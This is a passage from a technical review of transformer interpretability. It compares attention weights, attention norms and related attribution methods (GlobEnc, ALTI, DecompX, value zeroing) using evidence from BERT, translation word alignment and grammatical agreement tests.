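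A word's information gain therefore grows with its squared distance from u_0, with more weight on directions in which the vectors v vary a lot. In practice, the plain squared length ‖u_w‖² also works well. In a corpus of 17 million words, a straight line relating squared length to information gain explained 83% of the variance among words with over 1,000 occurrences.

However, part of the relation is an artefact of rarity. Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus so that no word carried any information about its neighbours. Rare words still had a large measured information gain, because the word frequencies among a handful of neighbours never exactly match those of the whole corpus. They report that the same bias affects the length of the vectors. They corrected for it by subtracting a baseline computed from words of similar frequency.

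The correction made a large difference in a test of whether length can identify the more general of two words, such as "animal" over "cat". The more specific word should have the longer vector. Using the uncorrected squared length gave the correct answer 94% of the time when the general word was more frequent, but only 25% of the time when it was rarer, far worse than guessing, because the uncorrected length mostly reflected which word was rarer. After the correction, the two figures were 76% and 62%.

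The BERT experiment includes no such correction. Oyama and colleagues cite it as evidence that less informative tokens have shorter embeddings, but the experiment measured the length of f(x), not of embeddings, and used frequency as a proxy for information. Comparing words of equal frequency could test whether the more informative ones have longer f(x). Even if they do, that would not settle whether the length of f(x) reflects the importance of "not", because information gain measures how much a word narrows down its neighbours, and "not" can occur near almost anything.

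Oyama and colleagues extend their theory to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2, where the relation holds approximately. In these models, the vector is the hidden state used to make the prediction, and its squared distance from a reference point tracks how specific the model's prediction is at that position. It doesn't measure how much the token contributes to other tokens.

### Frequency in hidden states and predictions

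A discount can arise in f only if the hidden states contain information about frequency. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found such information in two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates. The size of these coordinates correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data, far more than for random coordinates. The correlation is strongest in the early layers for one coordinate and in the middle layers for the other, and excluding special tokens doesn't change the overall trend. When they disabled both coordinates by zeroing 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, accuracy on MNLI, a test of logical inference between sentences, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random coordinates had no effect.

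Puccetti and colleagues trained smaller BERT models from scratch to test whether frequency causes these outliers. For one model, they replaced many frequent tokens in the training text with rare ones. Removing the outlier with the largest effect lowered that model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 12.7 points for a model trained on the ordinary text. But the altered text also made the model worse overall (76.8% against 79.6%), and they accept that this may explain part of the difference.

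The outliers may explain the short vectors, although neither team tested this. Because normalisation keeps the hidden state at a similar length, a large value in one coordinate leaves less for the others. For example, if two hidden states both have length 20, about the average in BERT, a rare token with 5 in the outlier coordinate would have a length of 19.4 across its other coordinates, while a frequent token with 12 there would have only 16. A head that did not use the outlier coordinate would then tend to produce shorter vectors for frequent tokens without any separate adjustment for frequency. One could test this by measuring how much of the outlier coordinate passes through W^V in each head.

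BERT also adjusts for the frequency of the words it predicts. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues removed a constant vector that BERT and GPT-2 add just before they compute word probabilities. Without it, the models predicted rare words more often and common words less often. The KL divergence between the average prediction and the corpus frequencies rose from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base and from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the largest. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) finds that a few directions in the output embeddings encode how often a model predicts each word, and that models learn this very early in training.

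In the 2023 experiment, the hidden states in BERT-base were almost perpendicular to this constant vector before the model added it (an average absolute cosine of 0.08). This doesn't contradict Puccetti's result, since the constant vector relates to how common the predicted word is, whereas the outlier coordinates correlate with how common the encoded token is. But it means that frequency in the prediction head isn't evidence for the discount in f, because a model can favour common words in its output and still give them short vectors when it encodes them.

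### Norms and human reading times

Some evidence that norms are useful comes from psycholinguistics. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, asked whether attention in the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 predicts how long people spend on each word. They divided the attention norm of each earlier token by the total to get norm-based weights that sum to 1. One of their two main predictors is the entropy of these weights, which measures how evenly the head spreads its attention over the earlier words. The other is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights from one word to the next, computed with a version of the norm that also includes later steps of the layer.

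They tested the predictors on 181 people who read stories one word at a time and on eye-tracking data from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. The regressions controlled for word length, word frequency and surprisal, which is how improbable the word was according to GPT-2's predictions. In the stories, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy predicted a slowdown of 6.87 milliseconds, compared with 2.56 for surprisal. The same increase in the change in weights predicted a slowdown of 6.59 milliseconds, compared with 2.82 for surprisal. In the eye-tracking data, the change in weights had a smaller effect than surprisal (1.05 against 3.81 milliseconds), and entropy had no significant effect.

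The advantage of norms over plain attention weights is less certain. Oh and Schuler report that norms generally improved the predictions, but they made this comparison on the exploratory part of their data. On the held-out part, they compared regressions with one, both or neither of the two norm-based predictors, but didn't test a predictor based on plain weights. For most predictors, the versions with and without norms also correlate above 0.85, so they can't differ much in what they explain.

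The study also concerns a different kind of importance, because entropy and shifts in attention describe the effort of processing the current word, not which earlier words mattered. A model could assign norms to the wrong words and still get the spread right. Oh and Schuler computed GPT-2's vector lengths but didn't compare them with word frequency.

### Left-to-right language models

The correlation of 0.75 comes from one model from 2018, and there seems to be no published replication of the frequency experiment in a left-to-right language model, including in work from 2024 to 2026. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies how token frequency affects attempts to trace a model's computations, describes earlier research on frequency as limited to representations, outputs and individual neurons.

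Recent studies of embeddings give mixed results. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots embedding length against frequency in OLMo-1B, early in training. With separate input and output matrices, the input embeddings all have lengths of about 0.8 to 1.0. With one shared matrix, length increases with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falls, so more common tokens have longer vectors over much of the range. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) measures variation instead of length. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the logarithm of a token's frequency correlates at about −0.5 with the average distance of its embedding from its own centre during training, so the embeddings of common tokens tend to move less.

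We can infer little about f(x) from these results, because left-to-right models such as GPT-2 normalise the hidden state before attention, which removes most differences in length. However, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* finds that although normalisation makes all token embeddings about the same length, one can still recover a token's frequency from the normalised vector. The value and output matrices could therefore turn that information back into a difference in length, as they appear to do in BERT.

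## Word alignment in a translation model

The frequency experiment had no independent standard of importance, because a common word can still decide a prediction. Translation provides one, since people who know both languages can mark which German word an English word corresponds to. Researchers can then check whether a model's attention weights or norms are largest for that word. Kobayashi and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on a small German-to-English transformer.

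### Gold alignments and the alignment error rate

Word alignment links each word of a sentence to its counterpart in a translation. For example, "ein Schüler" and "a student" have the links ein–a and Schüler–student. Gold alignments are the links that human annotators mark. Annotators often distinguish sure links from possible ones, which they use in cases such as when an idiom has no word-for-word equivalent.

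The usual measure of quality is the alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000. With A for the links that a method proposes, S for the sure links and P for the possible links (which include the sure ones), it is

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A lower alignment error rate is better, and papers usually give it as a percentage. Suppose a sentence has five sure links and no other possible links. A method that proposes four links and gets three right has an error rate of 1 − 6/9, or 33.3%. Removing the wrong link would lower the rate to 25%, and replacing it with a correct one would lower it to 11.1%.

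Annotators mark which words are linked, but not how strongly. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, points out that people can't assign real-valued weights to pairs of words, so there is no ground truth for a whole distribution of attention. An alignment test therefore checks only which German word gets the highest score, and can't show that a norm twice as large means twice the importance.

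### Design and results

The model has an encoder, which reads the German sentence, and a decoder, which generates the English translation one token at a time. Each has six layers with four heads per layer. Every decoder layer includes an attention step in which the query comes from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's final hidden states for the German tokens. The transformed vectors therefore belong to the German tokens.

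Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model five times on proceedings of the European Parliament, using different random seeds. They then fed it the human translation of each test sentence word by word, instead of the model's own output. They aligned each English word with the German word that had the highest attention weight, or the highest attention norm. To score a whole layer, they added up the weights of its four heads, or added up the four heads' vectors and took the length of the sum.

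At each step, the decoder receives one English word and predicts the next, so an alignment could use either word. When the decoder has received "a" and is about to predict "student", heads in the early layers favour "ein", which corresponds to the input word, while heads in the later layers favour "Schüler", which corresponds to the output word. Kobayashi's team scored the alignments both ways. The table gives error rates in per cent, with standard deviations over the five seeds for the best layers.

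| Setting | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Input word, best layer | 29.8 ± 3.7 | 25.0 ± 1.5 |
| Input word, average over layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Output word, best layer | 47.7 ± 1.7 | 41.4 ± 1.4 |
| Output word, average over layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Norms did better than weights throughout, and again in a second model with eight heads per layer. The best-layer errors in that model were 38.7 for weights and 26.3 for norms with the input word, and 49.3 and 43.4 with the output word. Two statistical word-alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, have errors of 28.4 and 21.0. Norms with the input word therefore had a lower error than fast_align but a higher one than GIZA++, even though the model was trained only to translate.

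The input setting is easier because the decoder already has the correct English word. In the output setting, the model may be about to predict a different word from the one in the human translation. If it attends to the German source of the word it predicts, this counts as an error.

### The end-of-sentence token

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the advantage of norms mainly to special tokens, such as the end-of-sentence token in the German sentence. Like BERT's separator, this token tends to have a large attention weight but a short vector. If it gets the highest score for an English word, they treat that word as unaligned.

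This rule favours a method that seldom leaves a word unaligned. If all possible links are sure, the AER is 1 − 2c/(a + s), where c is the number of correct links, a the number proposed and s the number of sure links. Proposing one more link raises a by 1, and raises c by 1 if the link is correct. This lowers the AER on average if the link's chance of being correct exceeds (1 − AER)/2, which is only about 35% at an AER of 29.8%. Norms discount the end token, so aligning by norms yields a German word where aligning by weights yields none. This lowers the AER even if many of the extra links are wrong.

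In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) tested a simpler remedy on the same kind of model. They set the weights on the end token and the final punctuation mark to zero, then chose the German word with the highest remaining weight. The error fell to 23.5 with the input word and 39.3 with the output word, compared with 25.0 and 41.4 for norms. With standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5, these gaps of 1.5 and 2.1 points don't establish that weights are better. But the results leave little evidence that vector lengths improve the ranking of ordinary German words. Applying the same mask to the norms would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

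Norms have the practical advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which token to mask. The value vectors of the end token were usually close to zero, but in one of the five models it was the final full stop whose value vectors were close to zero.

*Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports good alignments from plain attention weights. For the same language pair, its error is 20.9 with the input word and 33.3 with the output word, both lower than Kobayashi's results for norms. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the same model configuration and training corpus but trained the model differently. They may also have treated the end token differently, since Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that earlier studies removed it before computing alignments. Kobayashi's experiment therefore shows that norms beat weights within one set-up,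 but not that good alignments require norms.

### Alignment and what the model relies on

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that many of the apparent errors reveal how the model works. Attention to the end token works as a no-op, so the decoder must rely on the English words already written. To test this, they added a little noise to the embeddings of one language at a time and measured how much the probability of the next English word varied. In a sentence containing "ladies and gentlemen", the earlier English words contributed heavily to "gentlemen". By contrast, the first fragment of the surname "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the German.

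Over the whole test set, 49.1% of adpositions (words such as "of" and "by") gave more than half of their attention to the end token or the final punctuation mark, compared with 24% of nouns and 6.8% of numerals. The choice of an adposition often depends on the preceding English word, as with "thanking … for".

An annotator would link "gentlemen" to "Kollegen", even though the model can predict "gentlemen" from "ladies and". The weights then score worse on the alignment test for correctly indicating that the German contributes little. The norms also indicate this, because they are all small for that word, but choosing only the largest discards that information. If the vector for "Kollegen" is the longest of several very short ones, the alignment counts as correct, although "Kollegen" may hardly affect the prediction. Alignment quality therefore tests plausibility and is only indirect evidence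 of faithfulness.

Methods that measure effects on the prediction more directly don't match the annotators much better. Chen and colleagues test one that masks each German word in turn and records how much the predicted probability changes. Its error with the output word is 38.1, and the error of a gradient method is 36.4. The comparison with 41.4 for norms is rough because the training runs differ, but an error of around 40 may partly reflect a real difference between the words the model uses and the words an annotator would link.

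The input setting has lower errors but is even less informative about predictions. The decoder has already received the word being aligned, so finding its German counterpart doesn't show which German word determines the decoder's next prediction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà analyse the output setting for this reason.

### The layer with the largest norms

Kobayashi and colleagues also examined whether norms can identify the layers and heads that align well. With the input word, the layer with the largest average norm also had the lowest error, 25.0, so one could have found the best layer without gold alignments. With the output word, the layer with the largest average norm had an error of 83.0, about twice that of the best layer.

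The correlation across heads reverses in the same way. Among the 24 heads of one model, those with larger average norms had lower errors with the input word (a rank correlation of −0.44) but higher errors with the output word (0.56). In the eight-head version, which has 48 such heads, the correlations were −0.26 and 0.40, and the first was not significant at the conventional 5% level.

Kobayashi's team left the reversal to future work, but the definition of the two settings explains much of it. A layer's average norm doesn't depend on which English word is aligned, so both errors come from the same layer, the second. Its attention is also the same in both settings, but the test assigns each choice to an English word one position away. A layer that finds the German counterpart of the input word will usually be wrong about the output word. Chen and colleagues found the reverse in the late layers.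 With the input word, their errors for layers 1 to 6 were 31.5, 22.7, 20.9, 55.7, 80.5 and 81.5.

The correlations across heads may therefore mostly reflect depth. If heads with large norms are concentrated in the early layers, which align with the input word, both correlations would have their observed signs even if norm and alignment quality were unrelated within each layer. Computing the correlation separately for each layer would test this, but with only four heads per layer, a single model would not give a reliable answer.

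A large norm doesn't guarantee that a head aligns with the input or output word. In four of the five models, the head with the largest average norm had an alignment error between 23.6 and 25.7 for the input word. In the fifth, the error was 77.5. That head's error for the output word must also have been above 80, since the average over the five models was 87.1 and the standard deviation was only 2.3. The head that contributed most to the decoder in this model was therefore doing something other than aligning words, which can't be determined from the norm because it measures only the size of the contribution.

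Context mixing in the encoder adds to the uncertainty. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, traced contributions through the encoder of a similar model and estimated that only 41% of the final vector at a German position comes from the token there.

### Later comparisons

Ferrando and colleagues also compared norms with a score that takes direction into account. It measures how close each token's contribution is to the layer's output, using the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates). A contribution scores zero if it is no closer to the output than a vector of zeros. For example, an output of (3, 1) is 4 away from the zero vector and 2 away from the contribution (2, 0), so that contribution scores 4 − 2 = 2. The contribution (0, −3) is longer but scores zero because it is 7 away from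 the output.

This score had an error of 38.8 on alignment with the output word in the fifth decoder layer, against 41.4 for norms and 47.7 for weights. A version of the norm that includes later steps of the layer scored 42.5. The comparison suggests that accounting for direction helps, but 38.8 is barely distinguishable from the 39.3 that plain weights reached with the two closing tokens masked. The figures for weights and norms also match Kobayashi's exactly, including the standard deviations, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

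In March 2026, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, which did not include norms. They tested eight methods on translation into English from German, French and Arabic. For each sentence pair, they computed a map of how much each source token mattered to each target token in an existing translation model. They then inserted these maps into the attention of a new, untrained model and measured how well it learned to translate, mainly using BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

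The eight methods are attention weights, five gradient methods that score the input tokens, one that scores a hidden layer, and value zeroing, which is the most similar to the attention norm. But Nourbakhsh and colleagues measure the effect of value zeroing by the angle between the model's hidden states before and after zeroing, and average over layers, so their results don't apply directly to norms.

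For German, BLEU rose from 25.8 without a map to 45.8 with maps from Marian-MT, whether the maps came from attention weights or value zeroing. With maps from mBART, a larger multilingual model, BLEU reached 51.4 with value zeroing but only 39.0 with attention weights. mBART's attention weights concentrate on the last source token, as in Kobayashi's experiment. Value zeroing can discount such a token if its value vector is short. Norms would do the same, so they might share the advantage.

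However, the gains don't directly measure faithfulness. Even at test time, the new model receives a map computed from the correct translation, so part of the gain may come from information about that translation in the map. In a second experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used Marian-MT's own translations as the target. Attention weights and value zeroing were again the best methods, but the maps still depended on the translation that the new model had to produce.

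The test may also favour maps that resemble attention, because the new model uses them inside its own attention heads. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each method's maps and checked how often it found the same top three source tokens. This overlap correlated with the BLEU scores at 0.88 to 0.97. A method could describe the original model accurately and still score badly if its maps are hard for a transformer to reproduce.

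## The rest of the layer and a test on grammatical agreement

The attention norm measures what a token contributes to the output of the attention step, which is only the first step in a layer. BERT then adds each position's previous hidden state to its attention output (a residual connection), normalises the sum, and passes the result through a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A second residual connection and normalisation complete the layer.

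Each of these steps can change how much a token's contribution matters. If the old hidden state is much longer than the attention output, even the token with the largest attention norm barely changes the sum. Normalisation multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor, so a contribution shrinks if it lies mostly in coordinates with small factors. The feed-forward network multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A contribution can disappear at the activation function or determine whether another one does.

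### An exact decomposition of the attention block

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norm to the first residual connection and the first normalisation. Write u for the sum that enters the normalisation when the layer updates token i:

u = x_i + Σ_j Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean m(u) of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s(u), multiplies each entry by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β:

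LN(u) = (u − m(u)) / s(u) ⊙ γ + β

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits into one part per token. The standard deviation doesn't split in this way, but it is a single number computed from the complete sum, and every term has the same divisor. If u_j is token j's term in the sum, then

LN(u) = Σ_j g(u_j) + β, where g(u_j) = (u_j − m(u_j)) / s(u) ⊙ γ

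Token i's own term contains its old hidden state x_i as well as its attention to itself. The extended norm of token j is ‖g(u_j)‖.

The decomposition involves no approximation, but it doesn't give the exact effect of removing a token. Taking token j out of the sum also changes s(u), which rescales all the other terms.

### The context-mixing ratio

Kobayashi and colleagues used the decomposition to compare what a token takes from its context with what it keeps. Let c be the sum of the terms g(u_j) for all other tokens, and p the token's own term, residual included. The context-mixing ratio is

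r = ‖c‖ / (‖c‖ + ‖p‖)

They computed the ratio on the same 992 Wikipedia sequences as in 2020, with about 12% of the tokens replaced by masks, and compared it with ratios that leave out some of the components. The table gives averages over tokens and layers as percentages.

| Components included | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, by weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, by norms | 85.2 | 84.4 |
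| Attention and residual, by weights, assuming equal shares | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Attention and residual, by norms | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Attention, residual and normalisation, by norms | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The 97.1% mostly reflects the length of the texts. In a sequence of 122 tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would give 99.2% of it to other tokens. The largest drop comes from including the residual connection. A ratio of 18.8% means the context vector is a little under a quarter as long as the part that the token keeps. The ratio for individual tokens ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%.

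Kobayashi and colleagues offer two reasons why the attention output is so much shorter than the hidden state. The transformation f shortens vectors, and heads give large weights to tokens whose vectors are already short, such as BERT's separator. To estimate the first effect, they assumed random inputs and identical weights in all heads. Under these assumptions, f multiplies a vector's length by about √(Σσ_k²/d), where the σ_k are the singular values of f and d is the size of a hidden state. This factor averages 0.88 across the layers of BERT-base.

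This effect is too small to explain the drop. If the attention output were 0.88 times as long as the hidden state, the ratio with the residual connection would be about 47%, not 22.3%. In RoBERTa-base, the estimated factor is 1.30, so f should lengthen vectors, yet the ratio is even lower than in BERT-base. Averaging probably matters more. A weighted average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors. For example, the average of 100 equally long vectors in independent directions, with equal weights, is about a tenth as long as each vector.

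The ratio falls with depth (rank correlation −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base). Context contributes more to masked tokens than to others in the middle and later layers of BERT-base (19–30%, against 15–20% overall), which makes sense because BERT has to predict the missing word from the context.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that attention has less effect on hidden states than researchers had assumed. They suggest this is why earlier studies could remove many heads, or replace their weights with uniform ones, with little loss in performance. But a low ratio in each layer doesn't imply little mixing overall. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% of what came in, only about 8% of the original token would remain at the end (0.812¹² ≈ 0.08). This calculation is rough because it treats lengths as shares, but it supports the objection in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*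 that the residual connection dominates the ratio even though the hidden state it carries already contains context from earlier layers.

### How the ratio relates to word frequency

In BERT-base, rarer words tend to have lower mixing ratios. The rank correlation between frequency rank and mixing ratio is −0.39 for attention norms alone, −0.84 when the residual connection is added, and −0.54 when normalisation is added as well. Leaving out CLS and the separators changes these figures little. Using attention weights instead of norms gives a correlation of 0.16.

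Kobayashi and colleagues take this as further evidence that BERT discounts frequent words. But the 2020 correlation of 0.75 concerned the length of the vector a word contributes to other tokens, whereas the mixing ratio concerns how much of a word's own representation remains at its own position. A preposition with a high ratio could take in a lot of context and pass it on, which would make it matter more to other tokens than its own meaning suggests.

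The relation also depends on the size of the model.

| Model | Layers | With residual | With residual and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| BERT-base | 12 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| BERT-small | 4 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity to learn the discount. The correlation for the full ratio also varies between training runs. Over 25 versions of BERT-base that differ only in their random seeds, it averages −0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the released model's −0.54 is relatively strong. With the residual connection alone, the correlation is stronger and more stable, averaging −0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

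### From one layer to the whole model

Explaining a prediction requires combining the scores from all layers. The usual method, attention rollout (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), treats each layer's scores as a matrix whose rows sum to 1 and multiplies the matrices of successive layers. If token B contributes a share of 0.3 to A in the second layer, and C contributes 0.5 to B in the first, this path gives C a share of 0.15 in A. Rollout adds the shares over all such paths. Abnar and Zuidema represented the residual connection by assigning half the weight to the token itself and half to attention, which is the "equal shares" row in the table of mixing ratios.

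In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) applied rollout to norms and added the layer's second normalisation. Because the feed-forward network isn't linear, they included only its effect on the divisor s. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks and compared each token's total score with its gradient saliency, which is the length of the vector produced by multiplying the gradient and the token's embedding entry by entry. The table gives the average rank correlations for film-review sentiment (SST-2), logical inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

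| Scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms with residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms with residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms with residual and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding the first normalisation makes the scores useless, but adding the second makes them better than they were before either was added. Modarressi and colleagues trace this to a few coordinates in which the learned factors γ are extreme. In these coordinates, the factors of the two normalisations are strongly negatively correlated across layers, so their effects may partly cancel.

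A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose token A contributes (0, 3) and token B contributes (1, 0). Ignoring the other steps, suppose the first normalisation multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second multiplies it by 0.1. A's length stays at 3, while B's goes from 1 to 10 and back to 1. Measuring between the two normalisations would suggest that B contributes more than three times as much as A, but B contributes only a third as much to the layer's output.

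The high correlations don't establish that GlobEnc is faithful, because gradients themselves only estimate importance. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that different gradient methods often disagree.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, tested the effect of deleting tokens instead. Their own method, ALTI, applies rollout to the Manhattan-distance score from the translation experiments. They argue that norms are unreliable because contributions point in many directions, which makes length alone a poor measure of their effect on the sum, and because Euclidean length squares every coordinate, which gives a few extreme coordinates too much influence.

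The table gives two measures for BERT on SST-2 and on a task in which the model decides whether a masked verb is singular or plural. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted probability after deleting the top-ranked tokens (up to half of the text), so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain, so lower is better.

| Method | SST-2: comprehensiveness / sufficiency | Verb number: comprehensiveness / sufficiency |
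|---|---|---|
| Attention weights with rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| Norms with residual and first normalisation | 0.134 / 0.180 | 0.273 / 0.152 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| ALTI with Euclidean distance | 0.300 / 0.045 | 0.374 / 0.088 |
| ALTI with Manhattan distance | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing length with distance to the output. Using Manhattan rather than Euclidean distance makes little difference in BERT, but more in RoBERTa (0.269 against 0.230 for comprehensiveness on SST-2). In BERT, direction therefore seems to matter more than the extreme coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues also found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI had a negligible effect. The norm that scored −0.21 against saliency does better than plain weights here, and slightly better than GlobEnc on verb number. The harm from the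 first normalisation therefore depends on the score and the test.

We can work out what the distance score rewards. With Euclidean distance, a short contribution t to an output y scores

‖y‖ − ‖y − t‖ ≈ t·y / ‖y‖

which is the length of t in the direction of y. Since the token's own hidden state dominates y, a token that adds something new, in a direction the hidden state lacks, gets little credit. For instance, let the hidden state be (4, 0), and let token A add (0, 1) and token B add (0.5, 0), so that y = (4.5, 1). The Euclidean scores are 0.11 for A and 0.49 for B. The Manhattan scores are 1 and 0.5, because Manhattan distance counts each coordinate separately. The better choice here depends on which coordinate the later layers use, and neither score takes that into account.

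Rollout reduces every contribution to a positive number before combining layers, so contributions that arrive by different routes can't cancel. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *DecompX* by splitting every hidden state into one vector per input token and passing these vectors through all the layers and the final classifier. Each token ends up with a positive or negative contribution to each possible answer, so the method needs no norm at the end. They report that DecompX consistently beats gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods in faithfulness tests.

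Modarressi and colleagues handle the feed-forward network by replacing its activation function with a straight line through the origin. For an input z, the line has slope act(z)/z, where act is the activation function, and they multiply each token's part of z by this slope. The parts still add up to the correct output, but they don't always match the effect of removing a token. If the activation function sets negative numbers to zero, for example, and token A contributes 1 while token B contributes −2, the sum is −1, so the output is 0 and both tokens get a contribution of 0. Without B, however, the output would be 1. B keeps A's contribution out of the output, much as BERT's separator keeps out other words in a head's output, and in both cases the token's own contribution doesn't reflect this effect.

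Kobayashi's team also analyzed the feed-forward network, which they had left out in 2021. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) treats the layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block and recomputes the map of token contributions after each component to show where in the layer a token gains or loses influence.

### Value zeroing as a score

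Value zeroing measures how much token i draws on token j without splitting the layer's output into parts. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi's team set j's value vector to zero in every head and recompute the layer's output for token i. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original, which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Euclidean distance and a rank-based distance gave the same pattern of results.

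Zeroing a token's value vector changes the attention output by a vector whose length is exactly the attention norm. By the layer's output, this change has also passed through both normalisations and the feed-forward network, without any approximation. The method leaves the residual connections unchanged, so when it zeroes token i's own value vector, the layer still adds that token's old hidden state. A token's score for itself therefore reflects only its attention to itself.

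### Finding the word that decides the grammar

The same team compared value zeroing with norms on sentences where they knew which word should matter. They took 4,276 items from five sets in BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In each item, they masked a word whose form depends on another word, the cue. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and the cue is "pictures". The other items test agreement between determiners and nouns ("these museums") and between reflexive pronouns and their antecedents. The team used half of the items for fine-tuning and half for testing. BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after.

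For each layer and each method, the team took the scores for how much the masked position draws on each token and rescaled them to sum to 1. They then measured the cue's share of the total and its rank. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores on both measures, while attention norms did much better. Extending the norms to include the residual connection and the first normalisation made the results worse. By these scores, BERT would seem unable to use the cue at all. Value zeroing gave the cue a larger share than any norm- or attention-based method, and it had the same advantage in two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

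Two further tests didn't rely on the cue's share alone. In the first, the team trained a classifier (a probe) to tell singular from plural using the masked position's hidden state in each layer. They measured how much the hidden state helps to compress the correct labels, where 1 means no help, and correlated this with the cue's share across layers. In the second, they blanked out one input word at a time, recorded how much the probability of the correct form fell, and correlated these falls with each method's scores, combined by rollout. The table gives rank correlations before and after fine-tuning.

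| Method | Probing: before / after | Blanking out words: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Attention norms | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms with residual | −0.35 / −0.24 | 0.03 / −0.05 |
| Norms with residual and first normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
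| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

(In the probing test, GlobEnc and ALTI are without rollout. Their figures there are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

The probing test can't distinguish value zeroing from attention norms. Each rank correlation is computed over 12 layers, so it has to exceed about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. Value zeroing just passes at 0.65 and norms just miss at 0.52, but this difference is far too small to tell the two methods apart. The probe's performance also rises steadily with depth, so a method gets a high correlation mainly if its scores rise with depth too. This is why gradient methods, whose scores for the cue fall with depth, get correlations between −0.77 and −1.00.

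A better comparison would use the improvement from one layer to the next, because a hidden state accumulates information while the score measures only what one layer adds. The fine-tuned model gives some evidence of this kind. Compression rises from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and the cue gets higher scores in these two layers.

The blanking test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Value zeroing does best on it, but its correlation is only 0.31. This is partly due to the task. In one example, blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99. If the other words hardly affect the prediction, their ranking is mostly noise, and no method could reproduce it. Modarressi and colleagues criticise the test for relying on rollout and for using a naive evaluation metric.

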